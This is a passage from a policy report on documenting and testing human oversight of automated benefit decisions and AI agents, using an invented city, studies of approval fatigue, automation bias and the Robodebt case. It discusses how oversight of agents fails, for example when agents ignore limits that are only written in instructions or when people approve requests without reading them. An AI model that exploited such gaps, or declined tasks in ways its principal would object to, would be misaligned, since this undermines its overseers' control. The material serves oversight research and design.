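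None of these measures can show whether an entry was true when it was made. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented records and ran them through an automatic format check. The check rejected every version with a missing required field and accepted all the others. It even accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the route for a challenge were empty. A properly filled-in record also passes when its contents are false.

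Some people falsify records. Brandes cites Chappidi and colleagues' survey of 100 practitioners on record-keeping for accountability. Most of those who noticed a change in their organisation thought it was for the better, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, chose flattering categories or made entries up. The city can reduce the opportunity for this by having software fill in the times, versions and screen. It should still interpret those entries carefully, since "nine minutes with the file open" may include a phone call about something else.

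The city also can't prove from its own log that the log is complete. Brandes draws on work by Zhao and colleagues, who show that records written only by the audited organisation cannot establish that it left nothing out. An outside source such as the bank's list of payments helps, because it would reveal a household whose money stopped without any record of a suspension.

### Retention, privacy and volume

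The AI Act's six-month minimum would be too short for the tenant. If the appeals officer rejected her case in July and she went to a tribunal in October, the city could by then have lawfully deleted the record of what happened in March. It would be better to keep records until the last possible challenge has ended, with a hold on any case still in dispute. The city also has to keep its copies of the model and the import tool for as long as the records that mention them.

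Keeping records longer increases the risk to claimants' privacy, because the records hold details of their income, health and household. The city can limit this risk by storing a reference to a medical letter instead of another copy, and by letting staff open records only for cases they are working on. Deletion is difficult if the records are also tamper-proof. Solozobov mentions this conflict in systems that write decisions to a blockchain, a shared ledger that nobody can edit, and the usual answer is to keep the personal data outside it. The city could likewise delete a claimant's details and keep only the codes, which would show that a record once existed but would not let anyone reconstruct the decision.

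Caseworkers also lose some privacy. If a log records a name and a time for every file, managers can use it to rank staff by speed, and caseworkers who know this have a reason to hurry. The record above uses the code C14 instead of a name, and the city could let only appeals officers and auditors see the list that matches codes to names. The city should also tell staff in writing whether managers may use the times to assess them.

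Recording everything would make these problems worse, as Cobbe and colleagues warn, and might not help the officer. Solozobov suggests three tiers of records: basic details for every decision, more context for a sample of those that cross a threshold, and full evidence where the stakes are high. This suits a payment company that handles thousands of transactions a second. The city has less need to limit which model inputs it saves, since 30 values for each of 100,000 claims would fit on a memory stick. It will want those inputs if an unflagged family later turns out to have been underpaid. It can save the full record of screens and actions for the claims that a caseworker opens.

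Making the records easy to search matters more. The officer needs to search by claim number to reconstruct one case, and by software version to find everyone affected by the same fault. A folder of 5,000 screen recordings would contain this information but would be too hard to search.

### Changes that should trigger an update

Records also show when the general description has gone out of date. The table lists changes that should prompt the city to revise it.

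| Change | Example | What the city has to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Model or software version | The supplier drops the twelve-month rule | The data-use entry for rent, the inspection statement and the error counts |
| Cut-off | The manager lowers it from 80 to 75, and the system flags 6,000 claims instead of 5,000 | The number of suspensions, and the average review time, which falls from 9.2 to 7.7 minutes |
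| Data source | Payroll figures start to arrive quarterly instead of monthly | The source, age and known errors of the income data |
| Supplier | Another company takes over the summaries of claimants' letters | Who can inspect what, the contract terms and the default settings |
| Staffing | The half post for reviews shrinks to three-tenths | The average review time, which falls to 5.5 minutes, and the longest wait |

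The last change is the easiest to miss because the software stays the same. The technical team has nothing to report, and the person who cut the job may never have read the documentation. The city should therefore make someone responsible for each kind of change, and for this kind it should be the caseworkers' team leader.

The city can also automate part of the work with a weekly check that compares the version numbers in new records with those in the documentation. The check could send an alert if they differ or if the average review time falls below, say, seven minutes. If the city had been running this check when import tool 4.2 arrived, somebody would at least have asked what was new in it.

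### Documenting an agent

The stages described so far come in a fixed order, but in an AI agent, a model chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools, so the order can differ from case to case. Suppose the city uses an agent to gather missing evidence on suspended claims. For the tenant, it might read her file, check payroll records and email her to ask for a payslip. For her neighbour, it might search a property register and write to his landlord, who would learn from the letter that he receives benefits and is under investigation.

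Nobody can list the agent's steps in advance, but the city can document the agent's limits. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, suggest that before an agent starts, the person in charge should write down its purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh when the rules don't cover a case, and the conditions under which it must hand over to a person. The city's entry also includes spending limits, the power to halt the agent, and the trace.

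| Field | The city's entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and values | Gather evidence that could settle a suspended claim; protecting the claimant's privacy comes before speed |
| Tools and data | The agent can read the claim file and payroll records and draft emails; it cannot open medical letters or other households' files |
| Actions that need approval | Any message to someone other than the claimant, and any change to a claim; the caseworker sees the exact text and recipient |
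| Limits | 40 actions and £2 of paid searches per claim; 50 claims a day; no decisions about payment |
| Handover to a person | Conflicting documents, any mention of eviction or illness, or two failed attempts at the same step |
| Who can halt it | Any caseworker for one claim, the team leader for all; halted claims go to the front of the caseworkers' queue |
| Trace | Every action with what the agent had read by then, the result, any approval and the versions in use |

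For each limit, the entry should state whether software enforces it or it appears only in the agent's instructions. An agent told to leave medical letters alone may still open them if its account has access to the folder. Baum and colleagues argue more generally that written limits achieve nothing without a mechanism that makes the agent follow them.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), which discusses a draft European standard on logging and oversight, also recommends that organisations document how autonomous an agent is and what happens if an action does not take place. The second is useful to the city because an email that waits a week for approval prolongs a suspension.

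The trace has to preserve the inputs the agent received at each step. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes between replaying a decision using its recorded inputs and asking a model afterwards to explain itself. If the agent wrote to a landlord, the officer can check in the trace which document contained the landlord's address and who approved the letter. An explanation the agent writes later is new text, with the weaknesses of a model's written reasoning. Retries also need a label, so that three attempts to send one email are not mistaken for three separate emails.

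Somebody should read traces both individually and across many claims. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a professor's diary and declines meetings. Each refusal has a good reason, but over a week most of the refusals go to students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The professor would object to this pattern but could not see it in any single refusal.

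### How often people check what agents do

An entry that requires approval depends on the caseworker reading what she approves. The best evidence on this comes from programmers, who have used agents longer than most people, and it suggests that approving individual actions is a weak safeguard.

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask for permission before most actions by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. Most requests are for something harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request per session with a plainly dangerous command. Only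 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for people who had already seen 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check. That check blocked 89% of the same commands.

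Independent surveys also find that people often approve agents' actions without reading them closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully checked most or all of the code an agent wrote. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who did not, a difference that remained after adjusting for how much they used agents. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. The sample was not representative, and people may not admit to all their habits, so the true rates could well be higher. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study, one participant blamed being "in a rush to deliver something", a pressure that a caseworker with nine minutes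 per file would also feel.

People can supervise an agent by interrupting it as well as by approving its steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from checking every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, although an interruption shows only that someone noticed something, and 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real programming sessions, users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but pushed back on the agent's response after about 46% of prompts.

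People seem to engage more with a plan than with a stream of small requests. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented and 3% of its permission requests, though this may be because plans contain more to disagree with. *Hedwig* (2026) found a similar preference in a survey of 21 experienced users, 11 of whom wanted the agent to check in at key milestones. The city could have a caseworker approve one plan per claim, then ask her again only before the agent contacts an outsider. At 5,000 claims a year, that might mean 6,000 approvals instead of 100,000.

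Anthropic's change also shows how an entry can suddenly become false. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several Claude Code plans began in automatic mode unless the customer had chosen otherwise. A small company whose documentation said "staff approve every action" would have needed to revise it that day, even though nobody there had changed anything.

### What developers disclose about their agents

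The city can't fill in its entry without information from the agent's developer. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched public documents on 30 widely used agents, as they stood at the end of 2025. They found no information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. Only four agents had a safety report about the agent itself and not just the model inside it.

Information on oversight was better but incomplete. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, while four that ran on their own had none. Some business platforms could only stop all agents at once, so the city would be unable to give each caseworker a stop button for a single claim. Ten agents provided detailed traces of their actions. Twelve either offered no usage monitoring or only notified customers when they reached a usage limit.

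Staufer and colleagues did not test the products, so an agent may have a stop button that is missing from its documents. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. Some of the products will also have changed since then.

Even a thorough developer can't document everything, because customers make some of the choices. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses build their own agents. By default, these agents need approval to act. But a business can turn this requirement off, and agents that start automatically can run without approval, so only the business knows which arrangement it uses.

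### Whether Article 14 can work for agents

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. In *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue that this assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents. An overseer would have to follow the agent's actions in real time, and it would have to be technically possible to halt or reverse them.

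They give several reasons to doubt both. Agents can work faster than people can follow, sometimes alongside other agents, and nobody fully understands how they reach their decisions. Somebody must specify in advance what should trigger an automatic emergency stop, which is difficult if the agent faces new situations. Reversal requires a safe earlier state to return to. The city could restore a claim record that its agent had altered, but it could not erase what a landlord had learned from a letter. Close supervision also costs money and removes much of the reason for using an agent.

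Gardhouse and colleagues see a second weakness in how the Act divides the work. The provider must design oversight measures, but in their reading the deployer has no clear duty to implement them beyond assigning competent staff. This is debatable, since deployers must follow the instructions for use, which must describe the oversight measures. The provider may also have difficulty if it bought the underlying model from a company that discloses too little about it.

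Baum and colleagues accept that people can't usefully watch every step an agent takes. They argue that limits set in advance, with handovers during the run and inspection afterwards, can satisfy Article 14. They acknowledge the risk of an "illusion of control", in which an organisation produces limits and inspection reports that change nothing. Their safeguards would make this easier to spot but would not prevent it. Their account covers one person supervising an agent, and they say it needs more work before it applies to an institution. A city would need that further work, because it divides oversight between a manager who writes the limits, a team leader who reads the traces and caseworkers who give the approvals.

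Another reply is that irreversible actions may be rare. In Anthropic's study of almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If that is typical, a deployer could require approval for those few and rely on undoing the rest when necessary. But Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions and could not see what happened outside its service. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where undoing a change is often easy. An agent that writes to landlords, employers and tenants would have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

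Automatic checks like Anthropic's are a third possibility, and judging by its experiment, they catch far more dangerous commands than tired people do. They can't meet Article 14 alone, because it requires oversight by "natural persons", but they could make that oversight more realistic by reducing the number of requests a person has to read. The documentation would then have to cover the checker too, including what it blocks, how often it is wrong and who may overrule it.

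The objection is strongest for agents that are useful because they act quickly in unfamiliar situations. The city's agent doesn't need to be quick, since a letter to a landlord can wait an hour for a caseworker to read it. If the city has no time for this review, it can remove the agent's ability to write to landlords.

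## Checking whether the documented oversight works

The city could describe every reviewer, power and time limit accurately and still have caseworkers who seldom notice a wrongful suspension. Its documentation shows that a caseworker is allowed to restore the tenant's payments, and the decision record shows that she had the file open for nine minutes, but neither shows whether reviews like hers correct the system's mistakes. To find out, somebody has to test the reviewers on cases where the tester already knows the right answer.

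### Green's criticism of oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all 41 assume, without evidence, that people can do the checking expected of them.

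The research that Green reviews goes back to 1983, when Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. Organisations install a machine because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine does it properly. Later work on automation bias found that people fail to act when the machine gives no warning, and follow wrong recommendations despite evidence against them. Training reduced these mistakes but did not eliminate them.

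Studies of predictive algorithms found that people often override them at the wrong times. Police in London judged face recognition matches correct three times as often as they really were. Judges in several US jurisdictions departed from algorithms' advice, frequently to detain people the algorithm would have released, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The main exception in Green's review is Allegheny County, where child-welfare staff overrode many of the screening tool's errors.

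Green's other criticism is that oversight policies make flawed systems look acceptable. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then the court needs to know whether it is good enough to do so. Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, had already warned that human oversight could become "an empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting anyone.

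The policies can also shift blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a face recognition match, the police chief and the suppliers, who had chosen to put the system into use, blamed the investigators. In the invented city, a manager could similarly blame the tenant's lost payments on the caseworker, whose screen never showed that the model had no rent figure.

Better reviewers would not resolve all of Green's objections. If a system violates people's rights even when it is accurate, effective oversight only makes the system easier to defend.

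### Newer experiments with professionals

Some of the older evidence comes from experiments with laypeople, who might be worse at oversight than trained staff, so the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do sums and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They then showed 12 pairs of these people to each of 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals. The professionals chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to, and earned more if that person did well.

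About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received them from an AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make participants more careful. They followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Participants who decided alone favoured women. This bias disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the discriminatory one. The fair AI did not remove the nationality bias.

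But participants often went against the AI's advice. Even when it rated one candidate two grades above the other, they chose that candidate only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Disagreement with an AI does not necessarily show good oversight, since these reviewers rejected much of its advice and still absorbed its bias. In follow-up interviews, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. The experiment involved a few euros and six facts about each candidate, so real decisions may differ.

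Language models add a new difficulty because they can support a wrong answer with convincing sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 skin-disease questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its citations. They judged whether the citations supported the model's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

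The harm was concentrated in cases where a wrong answer seemed well supported. When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. The finding still matters to the city if its language model quotes the tenant's letter to support each summary, because a caseworker may accept a wrong summary when the quoted line looks relevant.

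Published rates of automation bias are hard to compare because researchers use different denominators. In the physicians' study, people changed a right answer to the model's wrong one in 17 decisions, which is 2% of all 736 decisions but 35% of the 48 in which this could have happened. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports harm from adopting a wrong AI output in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. The AI was wrong in 120 of those observations, so the rate among its mistakes was 10%. An assessor should use the number of wrong outputs as the denominator, because otherwise inattentive reviewers can look reliable when the system is accurate.

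Counting wrong decisions can also miss the effects of a heavy workload. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They replaced a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one in about 7% of 560 assessments, with or without time pressure. But under time pressure, the estimates affected by the AI's mistakes were further from the truth.

### Where human review helped

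Some of the best evidence in favour of human review comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its software recommends 100 candidates for each vacancy, and a recruiter can look through them or skip them and search the CV database. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, used records from 58,765 vacancies to compare men's and women's chances of making the list, expressed as a ratio where 1 means equal chances.

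| Who selects the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI alone (its top candidates, without any human selection) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skip the recommendations | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who look at the recommendations and then search | 0.854 |

Recruiters who used both their own searches and the AI's recommendations did best in their own searches after seeing the recommendations, with a ratio of 0.876, compared with 0.791 when they picked from the AI's list. The lists also became more balanced as recruiters moved from glancing at candidates to opening their CVs and contacting them. This suggests that the freedom to look beyond the AI's suggestions mattered, and perhaps the effort did too. But recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on how difficult a vacancy seemed, so the vacancies may have differed in other ways. One of the researchers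 works for Jobindex.

Review can also improve when AI helps people check documents. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewing debt claims that the defendant has not answered. Reviewers who used the assistant with citations to the documents made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. They also worked 24% to 34% faster.

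A person working with an AI does not necessarily do better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises randomised trials in which physicians with a language model did better than physicians without one, but not necessarily better than the model alone. In one trial, the physicians with the model also took longer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

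The successful reviewers had advantages that the city's caseworkers lack. The physicians recorded their own answer first, the recruiters could search for candidates the AI had missed, and the debt reviewers had evidence for each point they had to check. None of these studies isolated the effect of these advantages, so the city can't assume that copying one will work. But it has little reason to expect good results from its current process, in which a caseworker sees the score first and has nine minutes to decide whether to disagree with it.

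### The EDPS's mistaken assumptions and its checklist

In its 2025 analysis, the EDPS lists common assumptions about oversight that are often wrong. They concern the technology, the reviewers, and the reviewers' working conditions. The table applies five of them to the city.

| Assumption | Why it may be wrong | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | They may fear the consequences if they override the system and it turns out to be right | How managers responded to the last ten overrides |
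| Reviewers know what to do | Many organisations never explain when to intervene | Whether caseworkers give similar examples of a claim they should restore |
| Explanations improve oversight | A simple explanation can make a wrong output more persuasive | Whether caseworkers catch more mistakes with an explanation than without |
| Reviewers share the aims of the safeguard | Targets may reward speed | Whether managers count files closed or mistakes caught |
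| Review makes up for a weak system | The harm may come first, or be too subtle to notice | How many households lose payments before any review |

The European Data Protection Supervisor cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices became significantly less accurate when they received a wrong recommendation with a short, easily understood explanation.

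The EDPS's example from Polish job centres combines several of these problems. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the power to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. A jobseeker who read an accurate description of the advisers' formal powers would have learned almost nothing about the chance of a correction.

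In May 2026, the EDPS turned this analysis into a checklist of about 40 items that EU institutions can use to assess themselves. It covers the workload limits and stopping powers that an oversight entry should cover, as well as measuring how many errors reviewers detect, planting anomalies to keep them alert, and reporting the results to management. It also includes reassessing the oversight whenever the system changes, since an update can make the reviewers' training obsolete.

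The checklist is useful for finding gaps, but it has no pass marks, and the EDPS states that it is not a formal test of compliance. An organisation can tick the box for recording overrides even if there have been none on record for a year, so an assessor still has to look at the results for each ticked item.

### What override rates can show

The override rate is usually the easiest result to obtain. If the city's caseworkers restore payment in 10% of their 5,000 reviews, they correct at most 500 of the 3,800 wrongful suspensions, and at least 3,300 households remain wrongly suspended. The city can conclude from this rate that review is ineffective if it knows roughly how many flags are wrong.

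A higher rate would not prove that review works, as the table shows.

| How caseworkers decide | Override rate | Correctly paid households still suspended | Claims with serious errors restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| They make no mistakes | 76% | 0 | 0 |
| They restore 76% of claims at random | 76% | 912 | 912 |
| They restore 10%, all of them rightly | 10% | 3,300 | 0 |
| They restore 10% at random | 10% | 3,420 | 120 |

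Caseworkers who make no mistakes can have the same override rate as caseworkers who decide at random. A low rate can also mean that the model is accurate. If a better model flagged only 1,250 claims and 1,200 of them contained serious errors, caseworkers who made no mistakes would override just 4% of the flags. An external audit found that Spanish police followed a system for assessing the risk of domestic violence in 95% of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) treats that figure as a reason to ask whether officers were judging independently, but the figure alone isn't enough to tell.

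Some official guidance suggests that a decision counts as solely automated if reviewers almost always agree with the system. Green objects that an algorithm that needs frequent overrides should be improved or withdrawn. A target for overrides would make oversight worse, because caseworkers could meet it by restoring payments arbitrarily.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a lender who refuses an applicant after the model predicted that she would repay. The lender may have information that the model lacks, or may be prejudiced, so the bank should compare the direction of overrides between groups and read a sample of the reasons for them. Green also recommends checking overrides for racial disparities.

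To find out which overrides were right, the city could have an experienced officer spend an hour on each of 100 randomly chosen claims that caseworkers have already reviewed. The officer should not see the original decision until afterwards. This works when a claim has a right answer, such as whether the tenant's rent is correct. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that undue influence is much harder to establish where people disagree about the right outcome, as they often do about fairness in hiring. For a discretionary choice, such as whether a family can manage without its benefit, the officer can check whether the caseworker considered the relevant facts but can't mark the answer right or wrong.

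### Time per case and planted errors

Review times can show that some reviews were too short to be thorough. If it takes five minutes to open a file and read the claim form, a caseworker who decides in three minutes has not read the whole form. If the logs show that 1,500 of the 5,000 reviews took less than five minutes, the city would have to acknowledge that at least 30% of its reviews were incomplete. A longer time doesn't prove that a review was thorough.

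A more direct test is to plant errors. Airports, for example, project images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans and immediately tell operators whether they caught them. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands was also this kind of test.

The city could create 50 realistic claims that the software has wrongly flagged and mix them into the caseworkers' queue. Suppose the caseworkers restore 30 of them:

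Detection rate = 30 ÷ 50 = 60%

Fifty cases are a small sample, so the true rate could well be higher or lower. The 95% interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95% of such tests, runs from about 46% to 72%. If reviewers caught 60% of the 3,800 wrongful suspensions, 1,520 households would still be without their money. Across the interval, that number runs from roughly 1,050 to 2,050. With 200 planted claims and the same result, the interval would narrow to between 53% and 67%, but even the smaller test shows that the reviews miss many mistakes.

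The planted claims should include several types of mistake, because the average detection rate can hide a type that caseworkers never catch. Suppose ten of the 50 have a missing rent figure, like the tenant's, and caseworkers catch none of them. More training would not help, because their screen doesn't show the data that the model received. The city would have to change the screen to show that data.

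Caseworkers should know that the queue contains test claims, but not which ones. If they aren't told, the test will feel like a trap, and they may become afraid to use their judgement. No real household's payment should depend on a test claim, and the extra work should not reduce the time spent on other reviews. The results will be too optimistic if the test claims are easier than real ones or if staff learn to recognise them.

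How often reviewers correct the errors a system flags can affect a whole programme. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a combination of AI flags and ordinary checks in the main US food-benefit scheme. When reviewers corrected every real error the AI flagged, 27 jurisdictions reached the target for accurate payments, but only 24 did when reviewers corrected 60% of them. Flagged errors that reviewers failed to correct mattered more than errors the AI missed, because flagged cases got no second check.

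### Decisions without the system

Planted errors show how often caseworkers fail, but not whether the score is the cause. For that, the city could give caseworkers 400 old files whose correct outcome it has already established. Half contain a serious error and half do not. The city shows the score with half of each group, chosen at random, and hides it for the rest. These are possible results:

| Result | With the score | Without the score |
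|---|---|---|
| Correctly paid claims that caseworkers restore | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Serious errors that caseworkers find | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

Here the score helps caseworkers find errors but also makes them more suspicious of households that have done nothing wrong. Over a year, the 20-point differences would mean that caseworkers find 240 more of the 1,200 real errors and leave 760 more correctly paid households suspended. The second figure is uncertain because the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 32 points, or about 300 to 1,200 households. Without the test, the councillors would not know that they had to decide whether finding the extra errors is worth the extra suspensions.

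### Agreement between reviewers and interviews

The outcome of a review should not depend on which caseworker opens the file. To test this, two caseworkers can review the same 100 claims without conferring. Suppose each restores 20 payments, and they make the same decision on 80 claims. That sounds like strong agreement, but if each had picked 20 claims at random, they would still have agreed on about 68. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, counts only the agreement beyond chance:

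Kappa = (80 − 68) ÷ (100 − 68) = 0.375

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A result of 0.375 is poor for a decision about a household's rent money, and for 20 of the 100 households the outcome depended on who reviewed the claim. High agreement would be less informative, since two caseworkers who never restore a payment would always agree.

Interviews can explain these numbers. In de Troya and colleagues' Dutch study of Avola, a participant from a civil society organisation said the public register stressed that caseworkers had the final say but could not show the conditions they worked under. Caseworkers might be short of time, and they had to justify to quality assurance staff any departure from Avola's recommendation. The participant was speculating about the pressure, so an assessor would need to ask the caseworkers themselves.

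Asking staff about particular events is more useful than asking how confident they are that they would catch errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a programming agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of what might be wrong. A caseworker who says she would notice a bad suspension may be just as mistaken. It is better to ask her to describe the last score she disagreed with, what she did about it and how her manager reacted.

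All these tests cover only the claims that caseworkers see, so even perfect results would provide no evidence about the automatic payments. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues that oversight depends on which outputs reach the reviewers as well as on how competent the reviewers are.

### Requiring evidence before deployment

Green proposes that a public body should have to justify its oversight before it starts using a system. It would first have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the system was. For the rest, suitability would depend on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far rigorous tests support the algorithm.

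| | Little need for individual judgement | Great need for individual judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly people, with the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

The city's automatic suspensions would probably fall under "people alone", because the law gives officials discretion over whether to suspend and 76% of the model's flags are wrong.

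If the algorithm passed this stage, the body would have to show that people can oversee it. Green suggests starting with quick laboratory experiments on laypeople, then repeating them with the staff who will oversee the algorithm. The body would also need a plan for monitoring that oversight once the system is in use, because people's responses to an algorithm can change. It would publish the evidence and could not use the system until the public or an elected body had approved it. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's approval for surveillance technology. Green's process would make senior officials answer for the decision to adopt a system, instead of leaving caseworkers to answer for its mistakes.

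*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists, which are efficient but may only assume that oversight works, with experiments, which can prove that it works but may need too many resources. Experiments require people who understand psychology or interface design. The results may not apply to another office, and it is unclear whether an organisation should repeat the experiments after every software update or change of staff.

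The 50 planted claims, 400 old files, 100 rechecked decisions and 100 double reviews would take the city about 200 hours of staff time, or 13% of a full-time post, plus the work of designing the tests. That seems reasonable for a system that wrongly suspends 3,800 households a year, but would be harder to justify for a small council that uses a tool on 200 low-stakes cases. Several councils with the same software could share the design and the test claims, though each would still have to test its own staff.

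Testing may also show that the system saves less than the city expected. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that meaningful review of general-purpose AI takes the time, attention and expertise that the AI was supposed to save. If the city's caseworkers need 25 minutes per claim instead of nine, reviewing 5,000 claims would take about 1.4 posts rather than half a post. Testing would reveal that expense before the city signed a contract.

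Delay is a more serious objection when a system would prevent harm. If the city postponed its software by three months, it would find about 300 fewer serious errors that year, some of which might involve households receiving too little. It would also avoid suspending about 950 households that were receiving the right amount, so waiting looks better in this case. The balance would be different for a system that rarely made mistakes and replaced a slow or biased manual process. Green's default of leaving decisions to people also risks discrimination, since Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals discriminated without any AI.

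The city could shorten the delay by running a three-month trial on live claims. The software would flag claims as usual, but the city would keep paying everyone while caseworkers reviewed the flags. They would review about 1,250 real claims along with the planted ones, which would be more realistic than a laboratory experiment. The city should decide beforehand what result would be good enough, because afterwards it would be tempting to accept whatever rate the trial produced. If the city wanted to be confident that caseworkers catch at least 90% of wrongful flags, they would have to catch all 50 planted claims to keep the confidence interval above that level.

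## Cases in which the description and the practice differed

Few organisations have tested their reviewers with planted errors, so much of the evidence about failed oversight comes from courts, official inquiries and journalists. In five cases, there is enough evidence to compare what an organisation said about human involvement with what happened, and to identify who noticed the difference. A sixth case, in Amsterdam, ended before the system went into regular use.

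### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received benefits. The department had already been comparing benefit records with tax records for years. According to the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), when the records didn't match, officers reviewed some of the files by hand. Robodebt's predicted savings depended on removing most of that work. According to Royal Commission text reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, the aim was to reduce, and preferably eliminate, human involvement on the department's side.

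Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the software often had only a person's total income over a long period, so it divided the total evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost her job, and claimed benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no income. If her employer reported the total for the whole year, the software would allocate A$1,000 to each of 26 fortnights. If benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar above A$100, it would calculate an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight. Over her 13 fortnights on benefits, this would add up to a debt of A$5,850, although she owed nothing.

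Before Robodebt, officers used income averaging only in limited circumstances, often after the person agreed that the result matched their real income. Robodebt applied it automatically unless the person supplied other information that the department accepted. The sentence "we use income averaging" would have been true both before and after this change.

According to LSJ, a journal for Australian lawyers, officials at another department warned in early 2015 that the scheme might need new legislation. The social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document in February that mentioned this possibility. The proposal that later went to Cabinet for a decision mentioned neither this possibility nor the intended use of averaging, and the Royal Commission found the proposal misleading.

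People exposed the problem by challenging their debts. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected averaging (Community Legal Centres Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*), but the department kept using it for everyone else. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to the financial regulator APRA's overview, *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The government did not stop relying solely on averaging until November 2019. By then it had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations*. The Commission recommended that agencies explain such systems in plain language and make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts (iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*).

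### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

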